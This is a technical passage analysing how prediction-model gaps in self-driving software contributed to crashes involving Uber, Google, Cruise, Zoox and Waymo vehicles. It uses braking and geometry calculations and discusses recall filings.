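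Real measurements are noisier than this, but the forecast has room for error. If the software had misjudged her speed by 20 percent, it would have placed her about 1.4 meters short of the lane's center or past it, which is still inside the 4.1-meter-wide lane.

To stop in time from 4.2 seconds before impact, the car would have had to brake at about 2.5 m/s², which a passenger might barely have noticed. At 2.5 seconds, the software expected a bicycle to travel along the left lane. The car had some 47 meters left and needed 42 to stop within its own braking limits, so even then a correct forecast would have let it stop just in time.

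Crude forecasts that assume pedestrians will keep moving at the same speed and in the same direction are surprisingly hard to beat over a few seconds. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) tested this method against neural networks on videos containing 1,950 pedestrians. After 4.8 seconds, the constant-velocity forecasts were off by 0.83 meters on average, compared with 0.91 meters for the best network that also gave a single forecast.

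The videos came from places such as university campuses and pedestrian zones, where people did not have to decide whether to stop for a car travelling at 45 mph. Researchers at Uber were more critical of the method. In *Predicting Motion of Vulnerable Road Users using High-Definition Maps and Efficient ConvNets*, Chou, Lin and colleagues (2019) argued that such models fail at longer forecasts because they ignore the surroundings that shape people's paths. That is a good reason to build a better model for a crowded street corner, but on Mill Avenue there was little to make Herzberg change direction. The main uncertainty was whether she would stop before the car's lane. A straight-line forecast can't resolve that, but it does show what would happen if she didn't stop.

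### The Volvo braking system that Uber switched off

The XC90 came from the factory with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could react to pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's setup deactivated both whenever Uber's driving system was in control. According to Uber and Volvo, the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals. The brake module also had no way to prioritize one system over the other if both sent braking commands.

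Volvo later simulated what its system would have done in Tempe, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and crossing angle. In each, she walked in a straight line at a constant pace. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 variations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its way. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

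Volvo had an interest in a good result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. The simulated slowdown from about 44 mph to less than 10 also looks slightly generous given the system's specifications. The system could avoid or mitigate pedestrian collisions at up to 43 mph, and could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph.

Physical tests give some independent support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car at the same speed and a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The NTSB reported that the standard Volvo system either avoided the dummy or slowed the car significantly before impact. In a separate test by the European safety program Euro NCAP, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at speeds up to 37 mph. That result is encouraging, although the car was traveling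 more slowly than the one in Tempe and the pedestrian was more ordinary.

Within months of the crash, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, also concluded that the Volvo system would have prevented or mitigated the collision, according to its chief research officer, David Zuby (Claims Journal, 2018).

The factory system only had to detect a person on a collision path and brake. It did not have to predict the crossing four seconds ahead or explain why people cross roads. The NTSB pointed out that Uber's own emergency response was weaker in some respects than the one it had replaced. A gap in the behavior model is much less dangerous when another system in the car can react to the resulting hazard.

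### Uber's repairs and its simulation

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on December 20, 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed how its software forecast road users' movements and how it braked.

The new software could assign a pedestrian outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing midblock. It also kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and used them with the label to predict the object's path. The NTSB lists no separate fix for objects labeled "other," but with their earlier positions kept, the software would at least have had a speed for them.

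After the crash, Uber phased out action suppression, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, and allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a collision less severe. It also kept the Volvo system on, having moved its own radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which braking command should take priority. These two fixes resolved the incompatibility that had justified switching the system off, and they took at most nine months.

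At the NTSB's request, Uber then replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. Uber reported that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 meters, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. The car would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact and avoided her.

This is weaker evidence than it looks because Uber ran the simulation itself, six months after the crash, on the case its engineers had most reason to study. The September version also included changes besides the repairs to path prediction, and it labeled Herzberg correctly, so the result can't show how much each repair contributed. The result is consistent with the estimate from her walking pace, but it doesn't show what Uber could have built by March 2018.

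The NTSB also recorded that Uber had planned technical and operational changes before the crash. It did not identify them, so its account doesn't show whether Uber already meant to close this gap.

### Whether Uber could have modeled the crossing

To apply the three tests, we need a description of the gap that is no more detailed than necessary. The least detailed one that would have changed what the car did is probably "something already in the roadway and moving across it may keep going." "A person pushing a bicycle crosses a divided road at night" is too specific, because neither the bicycle nor the darkness should have affected the forecast. "A pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk" is also too specific, because it depends on a label that the software never got right.

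Uber clearly had jaywalking on record. Its operators trained on a closed course with motorized dummies standing in for pedestrians, including jaywalkers, and the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* lists jaywalkers among the situations that the training covered. In interviews, operators described encountering jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves. The NTSB calls these encounters routine in one place and occasional in another, but either description is enough to show that Uber knew of the behavior.

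The fleet had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, for a total of some 560,000 miles. If a person had walked across the road in front of a test car only once every 10,000 miles, the logs from this route would have held about 56 examples. Such crossings were far more common than a once-in-100-million-mile event that a developer might never see.

The NTSB put the number of pedestrians killed on American roads in 2016 at nearly 6,000. In a statement on the Tempe crash, its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, noted that over 70 percent of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections, away from crosswalks.

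This stretch of Mill Avenue had no recorded pedestrian injuries or deaths in ten years, but pedestrians had crossed there before, as Streetsblog USA (2019) reported. The city had put up four signs telling people not to cross, next to a brick pattern in the median that looked like a path.

Existing methods could represent the pedestrian's motion. The best evidence is that Uber's own software could already project forward the motion of anyone it consistently labeled a pedestrian. The technique was also old. *Intentions of Vulnerable Road Users* (2018), from the month of the crash, cites work from 2004 and 2008 on tracking pedestrians with Kalman filters, a standard method for estimating position and speed from noisy measurements. Chou and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the tracking modules of most existing autonomous systems used either constant-velocity or random-motion models.

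The best objection is that Herzberg was hard to classify. She wore a dark coat, her bicycle had no side reflectors, and a person walking beside a bicycle looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist. *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques* (2018) ran a widely used object detector on the video of the crash, and it did not detect her until about one second before impact. The NTSB also called object identification challenging for any driving system.

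However, the dashcam video makes the task look harder than it was. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than in the video, and a police officer driving the Volvo could see a similarly dressed colleague from 637 feet away. More important, lidar supplies its own light, and it had detected Herzberg 5.2 seconds before impact. The difficulty of classifying her explains why the labels kept changing, but not why each change should erase her earlier positions. If anything, engineers who expect unstable labels have more reason to keep those positions.

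Uber's defense is strongest on the test of usability. A car that slowed for everything moving toward its lane would slow for people who walk to the edge of the lane and wait for it to pass, as Arizona law required Herzberg to do, and for drivers who roll forward in the middle of an intersection before turning left. To limit these false alarms, engineers would have to use the map and the object's speed as well as a straight-line projection of its path.

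Slowing for pedestrians who might cross would have delayed cars very little on this stretch of road. The city counted 66 pedestrians there in 24 hours in June 2018, on a day when a nearby concert had probably raised the number. Suppose all of them crossed and each would have made a passing car slow down during a 10-second window. Those windows add up to 11 minutes a day, so a car passing at a random moment would have to slow down less than once in 100 passes. Even if every pedestrian then stopped and waited, the car would only have braked gently for a few seconds.

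Hard braking is a more difficult case because false alarms can cause rear-end crashes. Other drivers had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. After the repairs, Uber reported no increase in hard braking for falsely detected emergencies, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph, and a false alarm at 45 mph is more serious. The Volvo system is better evidence that a car can brake hard in emergencies without frequent false alarms, because Volvo sold it as standard equipment to drivers who would not have put up with repeated hard braking for no reason.

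The gap therefore passes all three tests, comfortably for gentle braking several seconds ahead and slightly less comfortably for emergency braking at the end. None of this depends on Uber's simulation.

Uber's remaining defense is that the system was still in development, so everybody expected it to fail sometimes, and the operator was there to catch the failures. This defense concerns whether Uber had to close the gap before testing on public roads, not whether it could have. Training operators to watch for jaywalkers was a reasonable way to cover a known weakness, as long as they were watching. But the software did not warn the operator when it recognized the emergency, and the car was less than four meters from Herzberg by the time the alert sounded.

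## Other vehicles given the wrong next move or the wrong pattern of motion

Uber's software never predicted that Elaine Herzberg would cross Mill Avenue. In three other crashes, involving cars from Google, Cruise and Zoox, the software could represent the move another driver made but expected a different one. In two more, no driver did anything sudden, but the software misjudged how an articulated bus would move in one and how a towed pickup would move in the other. These five other crashes were minor, and only one injured anybody.

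### A bus that did not yield: Mountain View, 2016

On February 14, 2016, a Lexus SUV running Google's driving software pulled toward the curb on El Camino Real in Mountain View, California, to prepare for a right turn. The right lane there is wide enough for two lines of traffic, and Google had recently programmed its cars to keep to the right side of such lanes so that other drivers could pass. Sandbags around a storm drain blocked the car's path, so it stopped. After several vehicles had passed, it began angling back toward the middle of the lane at about 2 mph and hit the side of a bus that was passing at 15 mph.

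*Scenes from the streets* (2016), a post by the Google project that became Waymo, says the software had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead of it. The test driver, who was watching the bus in the mirror, expected the same thing. In CIO's *Google explains why its self-driving car crashed into that bus*, Chris Urmson, the project's director, said the car estimated that there was too little room for the bus to get through and so assumed that the driver would stop. The post's explanation suggests a mistaken belief about who gives way, while Urmson's suggests a mistaken estimate of the free space or of how the bus driver would judge it. Google did not publish enough to show which mistake mattered more.

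The car had time to detect that its prediction was wrong. Carrier Management (2016) reported that the car struck the flexible joint in the middle of the bus three seconds after the car and its driver predicted that the bus would let them in. Photographs show scrapes around a passenger door. If the car first touched the bus 7 to 10 meters behind the bus's front bumper, the front of the bus had passed the car at least a second earlier. At 2 mph, the car could have stopped within about 20 centimeters by braking gently.

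The bus would have had to start slowing even before that. At a steady 15 mph it covered 20 meters in those three seconds, so its front was some 10 to 13 meters behind the point of contact when they began. To stop short of the car, the bus driver needed to brake immediately at about 2 meters per second squared, as for a red light. A bus still doing 15 mph a second later was probably not going to yield.

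The least detailed description that would have kept the car out of the way is "a vehicle coming up from behind may keep going." This behavior was already known, and Google called the crash an example of a misunderstanding that happens between human drivers every day. A constant-velocity forecast could have represented it, since it would have put the bus beside the car. The car could also have acted on that forecast, because waiting for the bus would have taken a few seconds. In heavy traffic a car that always waits might never get out, but one moving at 2 mph can edge forward, watch whether the other driver slows, and stop if not.

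Google's best defense is that its test driver made the same mistake. A regulator who compared the car with a human driver might accept that, although one driver's expectation doesn't show what a careful and competent driver would have done. The car also had little room to merge. Pritchard (2016) reported in *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus* that footage from the bus showed not much more than a car length between the bus and the vehicle ahead. The transit agency concluded from the footage that its driver was not responsible, and Google accepted some responsibility.

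Google then changed its software so that its cars would treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. It also planned 3,500 new tests, according to Motor Authority's *Google explains how its autonomous Lexus ran into a bus*. The software change is sensible, but it does not cover small cars, whose drivers also decline to yield. Lowering the predicted odds that a bus will yield helps only if the planner takes the less likely outcome into account. If the odds fall from 90 percent to 60 percent and the planner still acts on the most likely forecast, the car pulls out as before.

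### An oncoming car in a right-turn lane: San Francisco, 2022

On June 3, 2022, a driverless Cruise car heading east on Geary Boulevard in San Francisco began a left turn onto Spruce Street on a green light. The turn was unprotected, so the car had to yield to oncoming traffic. A Toyota Prius was coming the other way in the rightmost lane, which was reserved for buses and turning vehicles, Cruise told California regulators in AI Incident Database's *Report of a Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2022).

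The Prius was doing about 40 mph in a lane with a 25 mph limit. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the recall filing on the crash, the company's software predicted that the Prius would turn right, into the street the Cruise car was entering. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a front-end collision, and the Cruise car stopped partway through its turn. The Prius went straight and hit its right rear. Police told The Drive that three passengers were in the Cruise car and two people were in the Prius (*Self-Driving Cruise Taxi Crashes With Passengers on Board*, 2022). People in both vehicles had minor injuries, according to Fox Business' *NHTSA investigating Cruise autonomous taxi crash in San Francisco*.

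Cruise called the forecast reasonable because the Prius was in a right-turn lane. But the speed of the Prius was evidence against a turn. A car going around a bend of radius $r$ at speed $v$ needs a sideways acceleration of

$$a = \frac{v^2}{r}$$

If the corner had a radius of 12 meters, a car taking it at 40 mph (17.9 m/s) would need about 27 m/s² of lateral acceleration, three times what its tires can provide. The car could take that corner at no more than about 23 mph. Slowing from 40 to 23 mph would take 15 meters at 7 m/s², and a driver who wanted to turn comfortably would start braking nearly 50 meters away. A Prius still doing 40 mph when it was too close to slow down enough for the corner could therefore only have been going straight.

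Cruise did not report how far away the Prius was when the software predicted the turn, or whether the Prius was slowing. If it was 80 meters away, a right turn was a reasonable prediction. If it was 20 meters away and not braking, the software was giving more weight to the lane marking than to the car's motion, much as Uber's software in Tempe gave more weight to the direction of the lane than to Herzberg's sideways movement.

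The gap can be described as a failure to account for the possibility that an oncoming car in a turn lane may go straight. People do this by mistake or to get past a line of traffic, and most experienced drivers have seen it. Cruise's filing mentions only one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns, but that figure doesn't show how often oncoming drivers went straight from a turn lane without hitting anything. Engineers could already represent this behavior in a model in 2022. TNT and DenseTNT, the goal-based methods mentioned earlier, had both appeared by 2021, and either could predict one path around a corner and another straight ahead for the same car.

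The gap passes the usable test for the decision to start the turn, provided that the Prius was in view by then, but arguably fails it for the decision to brake. Cruise argued that its car had to decide between two risks and chose the one with the least potential for a serious collision. That is a fair account of a car already in the middle of the intersection, where stopping protects it from a Prius that turns right but exposes it to one that goes straight, and finishing the turn does the reverse. But the car could have waited before turning. Another car three seconds away at 40 mph is 54 meters away, close enough for lidar to detect if nothing is in between, and letting it pass takes almost no time.

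Police found the other driver most at fault. That finding does not rule out a gap in the autonomous vehicle's model of other drivers, because a developer can model speeding and misuse of lanes as well as it can model lawful driving.

After the crash, Cruise stopped its cars from making unprotected left turns and shrank the area they drove in. On July 6 it released new software that improved prediction "in various ways." Cruise determined that the updated system would have taken a different path and avoided the collision, and it then gradually resumed the turns. Carrier Management (2022) reported that NHTSA had opened a special investigation of a Cruise crash, apparently this one. Cruise wrote in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), an attachment to the recall filing, that it filed the recall because NHTSA suggested it as the way to inform the public.

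### A car that stopped after all: Las Vegas, 2025

The Zoox crash in Las Vegas on April 8, 2025, involved the opposite mistake from the one at Mountain View. An empty robotaxi was traveling at more than 40 mph when a passenger car approached its lane from the side. The software predicted that the car would keep coming, so the robotaxi slowed and steered right. The other driver instead stopped and stayed in the shoulder lane, according to a Zoox statement in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*. The two vehicles collided, and nobody was hurt.

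Steering right would presumably have taken the robotaxi behind the other car if that car had kept crossing from right to left. But the car stopped, so steering right took the robotaxi toward it. According to Zoox, the other car never left the shoulder lane, so the robotaxi would probably have missed it by staying in its own lane.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other vehicle would proceed. The filing describes a vehicle that crept out of a driveway in stages and then halted, whereas Zoox's public statement describes it as "quickly approaching" the robotaxi's lane. A driver who edges out of a driveway is usually looking for a gap and will often stop. The prediction would be easier to defend if the car came out fast, since that gives much less sign of stopping. The two descriptions could apply to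 different moments, but Zoox did not reconcile them.

Zoox also concluded from simulation that the problem arose only above 40 mph, but did not explain why. The reason may be stopping distance. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 9 meters to stop from 25 mph and 23 meters from 40 mph, so a faster car has to act on a forecast earlier and has less room to correct for an error. That would explain why the robotaxi could not recover, but not why its forecast would be more confident at higher speeds, as Zoox described the cause. Perhaps the software took the robotaxi's own speed into account when it predicted what the other driver would do.

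It was already known that a car edging toward the road from a driveway may stop, since this happens on any street with driveways. Zoox's prediction software could also express this possibility, because it already produced several weighted paths for each road user, but the weights were wrong. The prediction would have been usable too, because the robotaxi could have slowed while staying in its lane, a reasonable response whether or not the car came out. Human drivers routinely slow gently for cars that creep toward the lane. A car that comes out fast is harder to handle, because slowing may not be enough and the robotaxi may have to swerve one way or the other.

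Zoox paused its driverless vehicles after the crash. Two days later it resumed driving them in areas where they stayed below 40 mph, and by April 17 it had updated the software on all its vehicles. Three weeks after this recall, Zoox filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) following a separate crash with a scooter rider.

Always assuming that other drivers will not yield would have kept Google's car beside the curb, but it would not have prevented the Zoox crash, because the robotaxi had assumed that the other driver would not yield.

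### Where the rear of a jointed vehicle goes

Driving software commonly represents a vehicle as a rigid box with a position and a heading. The software can then work out where the rear is from the position of the front and the heading. This works for a car but not for a vehicle with a joint, because the two parts can point in different directions.

Suppose that the rear section has length $L$ and that the vehicle bends by an angle $\varphi$ at the joint. Software that treats the whole vehicle as one rigid body, aligned with the front section, will misplace the rear end sideways by

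$$e = L \sin\varphi$$

An 18-meter bus with its joint 10 meters from the front has an 8-meter rear section. As the bus pulls away from a stop on the right side of the road, its front section might point 20 degrees to the left, toward the traffic lane, while its rear section is still parallel to the curb. A rigid model would then place the back of the bus $8 \times \sin 20° \approx 2.7$ meters too far to the right, probably on the sidewalk, and a car coming up from behind would miscalculate the room it had to pass. Even a 10-degree bend gives an error of 1.4 meters.

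The software also has to predict how the bend will change. If the front section drives straight ahead, it pulls the rear section into line behind it. For moderate angles, the bend remaining after the vehicle has traveled a distance $s$ is approximately

$$\varphi(s) = \varphi_0 \, e^{-s/d}$$

where $\varphi_0$ is the starting angle and $d$ is the distance from the joint to the rear axle. If $d$ is 6 meters, a 20-degree bend shrinks to about 7 degrees after 6 meters and to 1 degree after 18. No knowledge of the driver's intentions is needed for this step, only the path of the front section and two or three lengths.

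The formula assumes that the rear wheels point straight along the rear section. If they are turned and stay turned, the rear section never lines up. When a truck tows such a vehicle down a straight road, the trailing wheels have to roll in the direction of the road, so the body settles at an angle to the road equal to the angle of the wheels. It travels partly sideways for as long as the truck keeps going.

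### Predicting the back of a bus from its hidden front

On March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph. The bus had pulled out of a stop into the car's lane and then slowed. Nobody was hurt.

Cruise's software represented the bus as two jointed sections rather than one rigid body. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the car first detected both sections. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one. The software kept predicting that the hidden front section was moving forward and that the rear would follow it, even though the rear section, in plain view directly ahead of the car, was slowing down.

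Modeling the joint therefore made the forecast worse. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* confirms that the car reacted to the predicted actions of the front section instead of the actual actions of the rear. The mistake was to infer the rear section's motion from the front's but not the reverse. If the joint moves at speed $v$ and the vehicle is bent by an angle $\varphi$, the rear axle moves at $v\cos\varphi$, which is 94 percent of $v$ at 20 degrees. The two sections can't have very different speeds for long, so if the rear is braking, the front is too. The software could have used the visible rear section to correct its guess about the hidden front.

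A small delay was enough to cause the crash. If the bus had stopped and the car was braking at 7 m/s² when it hit at 10 mph, the car needed only another 1.4 meters to stop. From an initial speed of 25 mph, it could have gained that distance by braking about an eighth of a second sooner. Cruise published neither the car's initial speed nor how hard it braked, so the true delay may be longer.

Of the five crashes, this one passes the three tests most easily. The behavior to be modeled is a bus slowing down ahead. Cruise itself called the bus's behavior "reasonable and predictable" and wrote that its cars met such buses every day. The software could probably express this behavior, because Cruise traced the flaw to a release of January 12, 2023, which suggests that earlier versions did not have it. Braking behind a slowing bus is also not a false alarm.

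Cruise argued that the circumstances were exceptionally rare, because the car had to see both sections of the bus and then lose sight of the front one, and the bus had to brake within a few seconds of that. It cited simulations and its fleet's record of more than a million driverless miles with no other collision of this kind. But the flawed software had been on the road for only ten weeks when the crash happened, so miles driven before January 12 are not evidence of how often the flaw would cause a crash. In any case, the known test concerns the behavior of the bus, and only the software error was rare.

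### Two Waymo cars and one towed pickup

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The tow truck was driving straight along the center turn lane, where it should not have been, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane on the right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car had a rider, and nobody was hurt.

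Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) states that the rearmost axle of the towed vehicle "had a significant steer angle applied." The pickup was facing backwards, so this was its front axle, whose wheels steer. Because those wheels were turned, the pickup did not swing into line behind the truck.

Waymo gave no angle or lengths, but plausible values would produce the crash. Suppose both lanes are 3.5 meters wide and the tow truck is in the center of its lane. The pickup is 2 meters wide, its trailing bumper is 4.7 meters behind the point where the truck lifts it, and it is angled 25 degrees from the truck's center line. The middle of the bumper is then $4.7 \times \sin 25° \approx 2$ meters to the right of that line, and the outer corner is about 2.9 meters to the right, more than a meter into the next lane. A car 2 meters wide in the middle of that lane has only 0.75 meters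 on each side, so its front left corner would hit the pickup. If the pickup had been directly behind the truck, all of it would have been in the turn lane.

According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the car "incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle" because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. Waymo did not disclose what the car predicted instead. The software may have treated the pickup as an ordinary trailer. An ordinary trailer with 3.7 meters between its axles, starting at 25 degrees, would be almost straight after 11 meters, or one second at 25 mph, so the software would have kept predicting that the lane was about to clear. Or it may have expected the pickup to travel in the direction its body pointed, which would also have taken the pickup out of the lane, to the left. The word "persistent" fits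 the first explanation slightly better.

The pickup was moving along the road at a steady speed and an unchanging angle. A much simpler forecast, which ignored the direction the pickup was facing and extended its observed motion, would have correctly predicted that it would stay in its lane.

The level of detail used to describe the event matters more for Waymo's crashes than for the others. Waymo, which had driven more than 10 million driverless miles by February 2024, wrote that such a combination of vehicles was exceptionally rare. It is probably right about a pickup going backwards with its wheels turned across two lanes. But predicting that something sticking out into the lane ahead may keep doing so would have been enough to slow the car down, and this prediction also covers badly loaded trucks and trailers that don't run straight. In these broader terms, the behavior was known, and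 extending the pickup's observed motion was an old technique.

Software that does not assume a trailer will straighten after a turn could avoid most unnecessary braking by watching the trailer for a moment. A normal trailer lines up within a few vehicle lengths once the truck is driving straight, and one that has not done so by then will probably stay out of line. Slowing behind a vehicle that already occupies part of the lane is justified in either case.

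The second collision shows a disadvantage of identical software. One human driver misjudging an odd load is little evidence that the next driver will, but both Waymo cars had the same gap. The behavior had been in the fleet's data for only a few minutes before the second collision, so it would be unreasonable to expect new software by then. A warning to nearby cars would have been more realistic, but Waymo did not report whether anyone at the company knew about the first collision before the second.

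### What the recall filings leave out

Google's crash did not lead to a recall. The other crashes did, and the filings give the following details.

| Crash | Vehicles covered | Software updated | Entry under "cause" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, left turn, June 3, 2022 | 80 | July 6, 2022 | Not reported |
| Cruise, articulated bus, March 23, 2023 | 300 | March 25, 2023 | Not reported |
| Waymo, towed pickup, December 11, 2023 | 444 | December 20, 2023, to January 12, 2024 | Not reported |
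| Zoox, Las Vegas, April 8, 2025 | 270 | April 16 and 17, 2025 | "Inaccurately confident prediction" above 40 mph |

The form has a separate space for the cause of a defect. Cruise and Waymo left it empty, and Zoox mostly repeated its description of the defect there. The descriptions identify what the software got wrong, in fair detail for the articulated bus but only in outline for the pickup. None explains why, for example whether the training data had too few cases, an engineer wrote a bad rule, or the planner did not use an available forecast.

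The repairs are just as hard to assess, because each company tested its own update and concluded that it fixed the problem without describing what had changed. The speed of the repairs is some evidence that engineers could represent these behaviors with their existing methods. This evidence is strongest for the articulated bus, where Cruise needed only two days, though the company may only have had to undo part of the January release. But the engineers already knew which case they had to fix, as with Uber's simulation after Tempe.

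### Whether mechanics are easier to model than intentions

The motion of articulated buses and towed vehicles should be easier to predict than a driver's decision. Two bus drivers in the same position on El Camino Real could have made different choices, and no measurement of the bus a few seconds earlier would have shown which one a driver would make. A model can only estimate the probability of each choice and update it as the bus gets closer. But the movement of a jointed vehicle's rear can be calculated with geometry from the path of the front, the lengths of the sections and the angle of the wheels, so engineers do not need to collect thousands of examples first.

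The advantage applies only to the link between the two parts. Geometry doesn't predict when a bus driver will brake, though this hardly mattered in the Cruise crash because the car needed only to respond to braking that had already begun. The software also doesn't always have the measurements it needs. It may not be able to detect which way a towed pickup's wheels point, and would then have to infer this from how the pickup moves.

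Cruise's crash also shows that software can do harm when it relies too heavily on a simple mechanical rule. The rear of a bus does follow its front, but the software applied this rule when the front was no longer in view. If Waymo's software predicted that the pickup would line up like a trailer, it too applied a sound rule where one of the rule's conditions did not hold. In both cases the sensors could have exposed the error, since the bus was visibly slowing and the pickup was visibly staying in the lane.

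For this reason the two mechanical gaps are harder to excuse than the mistakes about drivers' intentions. The Google, Cruise and Zoox cars each had to predict what a person would do, and the companies can at least argue that the prediction was reasonable at the time. With the bus and the pickup, the cars mainly needed to rely on the motion already visible in front of them.

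## A pedestrian thrown into the next lane: San Francisco, 2023

The articulated bus and the towed pickup were each a single object that moved in an unusual way. In the Cruise crash of October 2, 2023, the software predicted the movements of two road users separately and did not account for how one might affect the other.

At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan Sentra were waiting side by side at a red light on Cyril Magnin Street in San Francisco. The robotaxi was in the right lane, and both cars were about to cross Market Street. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, apparently signaling to oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over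 her, stopped briefly, and then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

Most of the evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned and released in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote a technical analysis, which is partly redacted. Koopman combined the timelines from both reports and advises readers to assume that the reports present Cruise as favorably as possible.

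### The last eight seconds

The last column of the table gives the steady braking, in meters per second squared, that would have stopped the robotaxi before the point where it hit her, assuming the brakes took a quarter of a second to respond. Exponent published the remaining distance only for the moment she landed, so the other figures are estimates based on the car's speed, rounded to the nearest 0.5. For comparison, a driver stopping for a red light brakes at about 2.

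| Seconds before impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | 5.5 | Almost none |
| 5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 | 0.5 |
| 4.8 | Her predicted path and the Nissan's become consistent with a collision | 15 | 0.5 |
| 2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 | 1.5 |
| 2.0 | The software starts to lose track of her | 17.6 | 2 |
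| 1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 | 4 |
| 0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 | 7.5 |
| 0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 | More than tires allow |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 | |

The software had tracked her for 30 seconds before she stepped into the road. It predicted almost immediately that she would cross the robotaxi's lane, but the car kept accelerating because the software also predicted that she would be out of the lane before the car arrived. That prediction was right, with more than two seconds to spare. Koopman objects that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The law also allows "any other action" needed to keep the pedestrian safe, so it is arguable whether the car broke the law.

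She stopped in the Nissan's lane 4.7 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The robotaxi then shifted slightly to the right within its lane for about 0.3 seconds, possibly to give her more room, but it did not slow down.

### What the software left out

According to Exponent, the robotaxi detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan accurately until the Nissan hit her. The software found that neither predicted path conflicted with the robotaxi's own, so it planned to drive on. It did not account for a possible collision between the woman and the Nissan, even though their predicted paths were consistent with one.

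The software did not predict a collision from the two forecasts it already had, so it had no forecast of where a struck person might go.

Cruise's software could probably have recognized the danger if its own car had been in the Nissan's place. On the morning after the crash, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, suggested simulating that scenario. His chief operating officer, Gil West, replied that he suspected the robotaxi would have stopped without hitting the pedestrian, according to messages transcribed by Luu, a software engineer who published notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. West was guessing, but any driving system has to predict that a car heading for a person in its lane will hit that person unless something changes. Cruise's planner apparently made this prediction only for its own car.

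Failures in perception and braking followed, neither of them a gap in the behavior model. Within a second of the first impact, the software's tracking of the woman became intermittent. The software last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, and by the end it was reacting only to an unidentified object ahead. She was in the robotaxi's lane for about half a second before the software commanded the brakes, and the car sped up slightly during that time. A separate collision checker predicted the impact 0.41 seconds before it happened, but the software didn't command the brakes until 0.16 seconds after that prediction.

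Better tracking might have prevented the second impact without any change to the behavior model. The Nissan carried the woman on its hood and roof for about 1.7 seconds, swerving left across the centerline and then back to the right. Software that had tracked her throughout could have measured her movement toward the robotaxi's lane by the time she came off the Nissan, when the robotaxi still needed to brake at only about 4. But it is hard to track a person tumbling on the roof of a car. Anticipating the collision would have given the robotaxi more time, and the software would only have had to track a woman standing still and a car driving straight at her, which it was already doing.

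### Whether the robotaxi could have stopped

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her entirely if it had requested braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact, the moment she landed in its lane. It was then traveling at 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s) and was 6.55 meters from the point of impact. At a braking rate of 8 m/s², the stopping distance is

$$d = \frac{8.2^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 4.2 \text{ m}$$

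This leaves about 2.3 meters, which the car covers in 0.28 seconds. Any delay in the software and the brakes has to fit into that time.

The brakes would have used up most of the available time. When the software did command braking, the car lost only half a mile per hour in the quarter second before impact, which suggests that the brakes took roughly 0.2 seconds to have much effect. That would have left the software less than a tenth of a second to recognize a person who had just landed in front of the car. Almost no real system would have stopped the car from that moment, though Koopman is right that it was physically possible.

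Exponent noted that earlier braking could still have made the impact less severe, but did not calculate by how much. If the software had commanded braking half a second before impact instead of a quarter of a second, the car would have hit her at about 13 mph instead of 18.6 mph.

The robotaxi could have stopped in time if it had responded to the first collision. It was then about 23 meters from where it would hit the pedestrian, so braking at 1.5 m/s², more gently than for a red light, would have been enough. Even if the software had taken a full second to react, the car would have needed to brake at only a little over 2 m/s².

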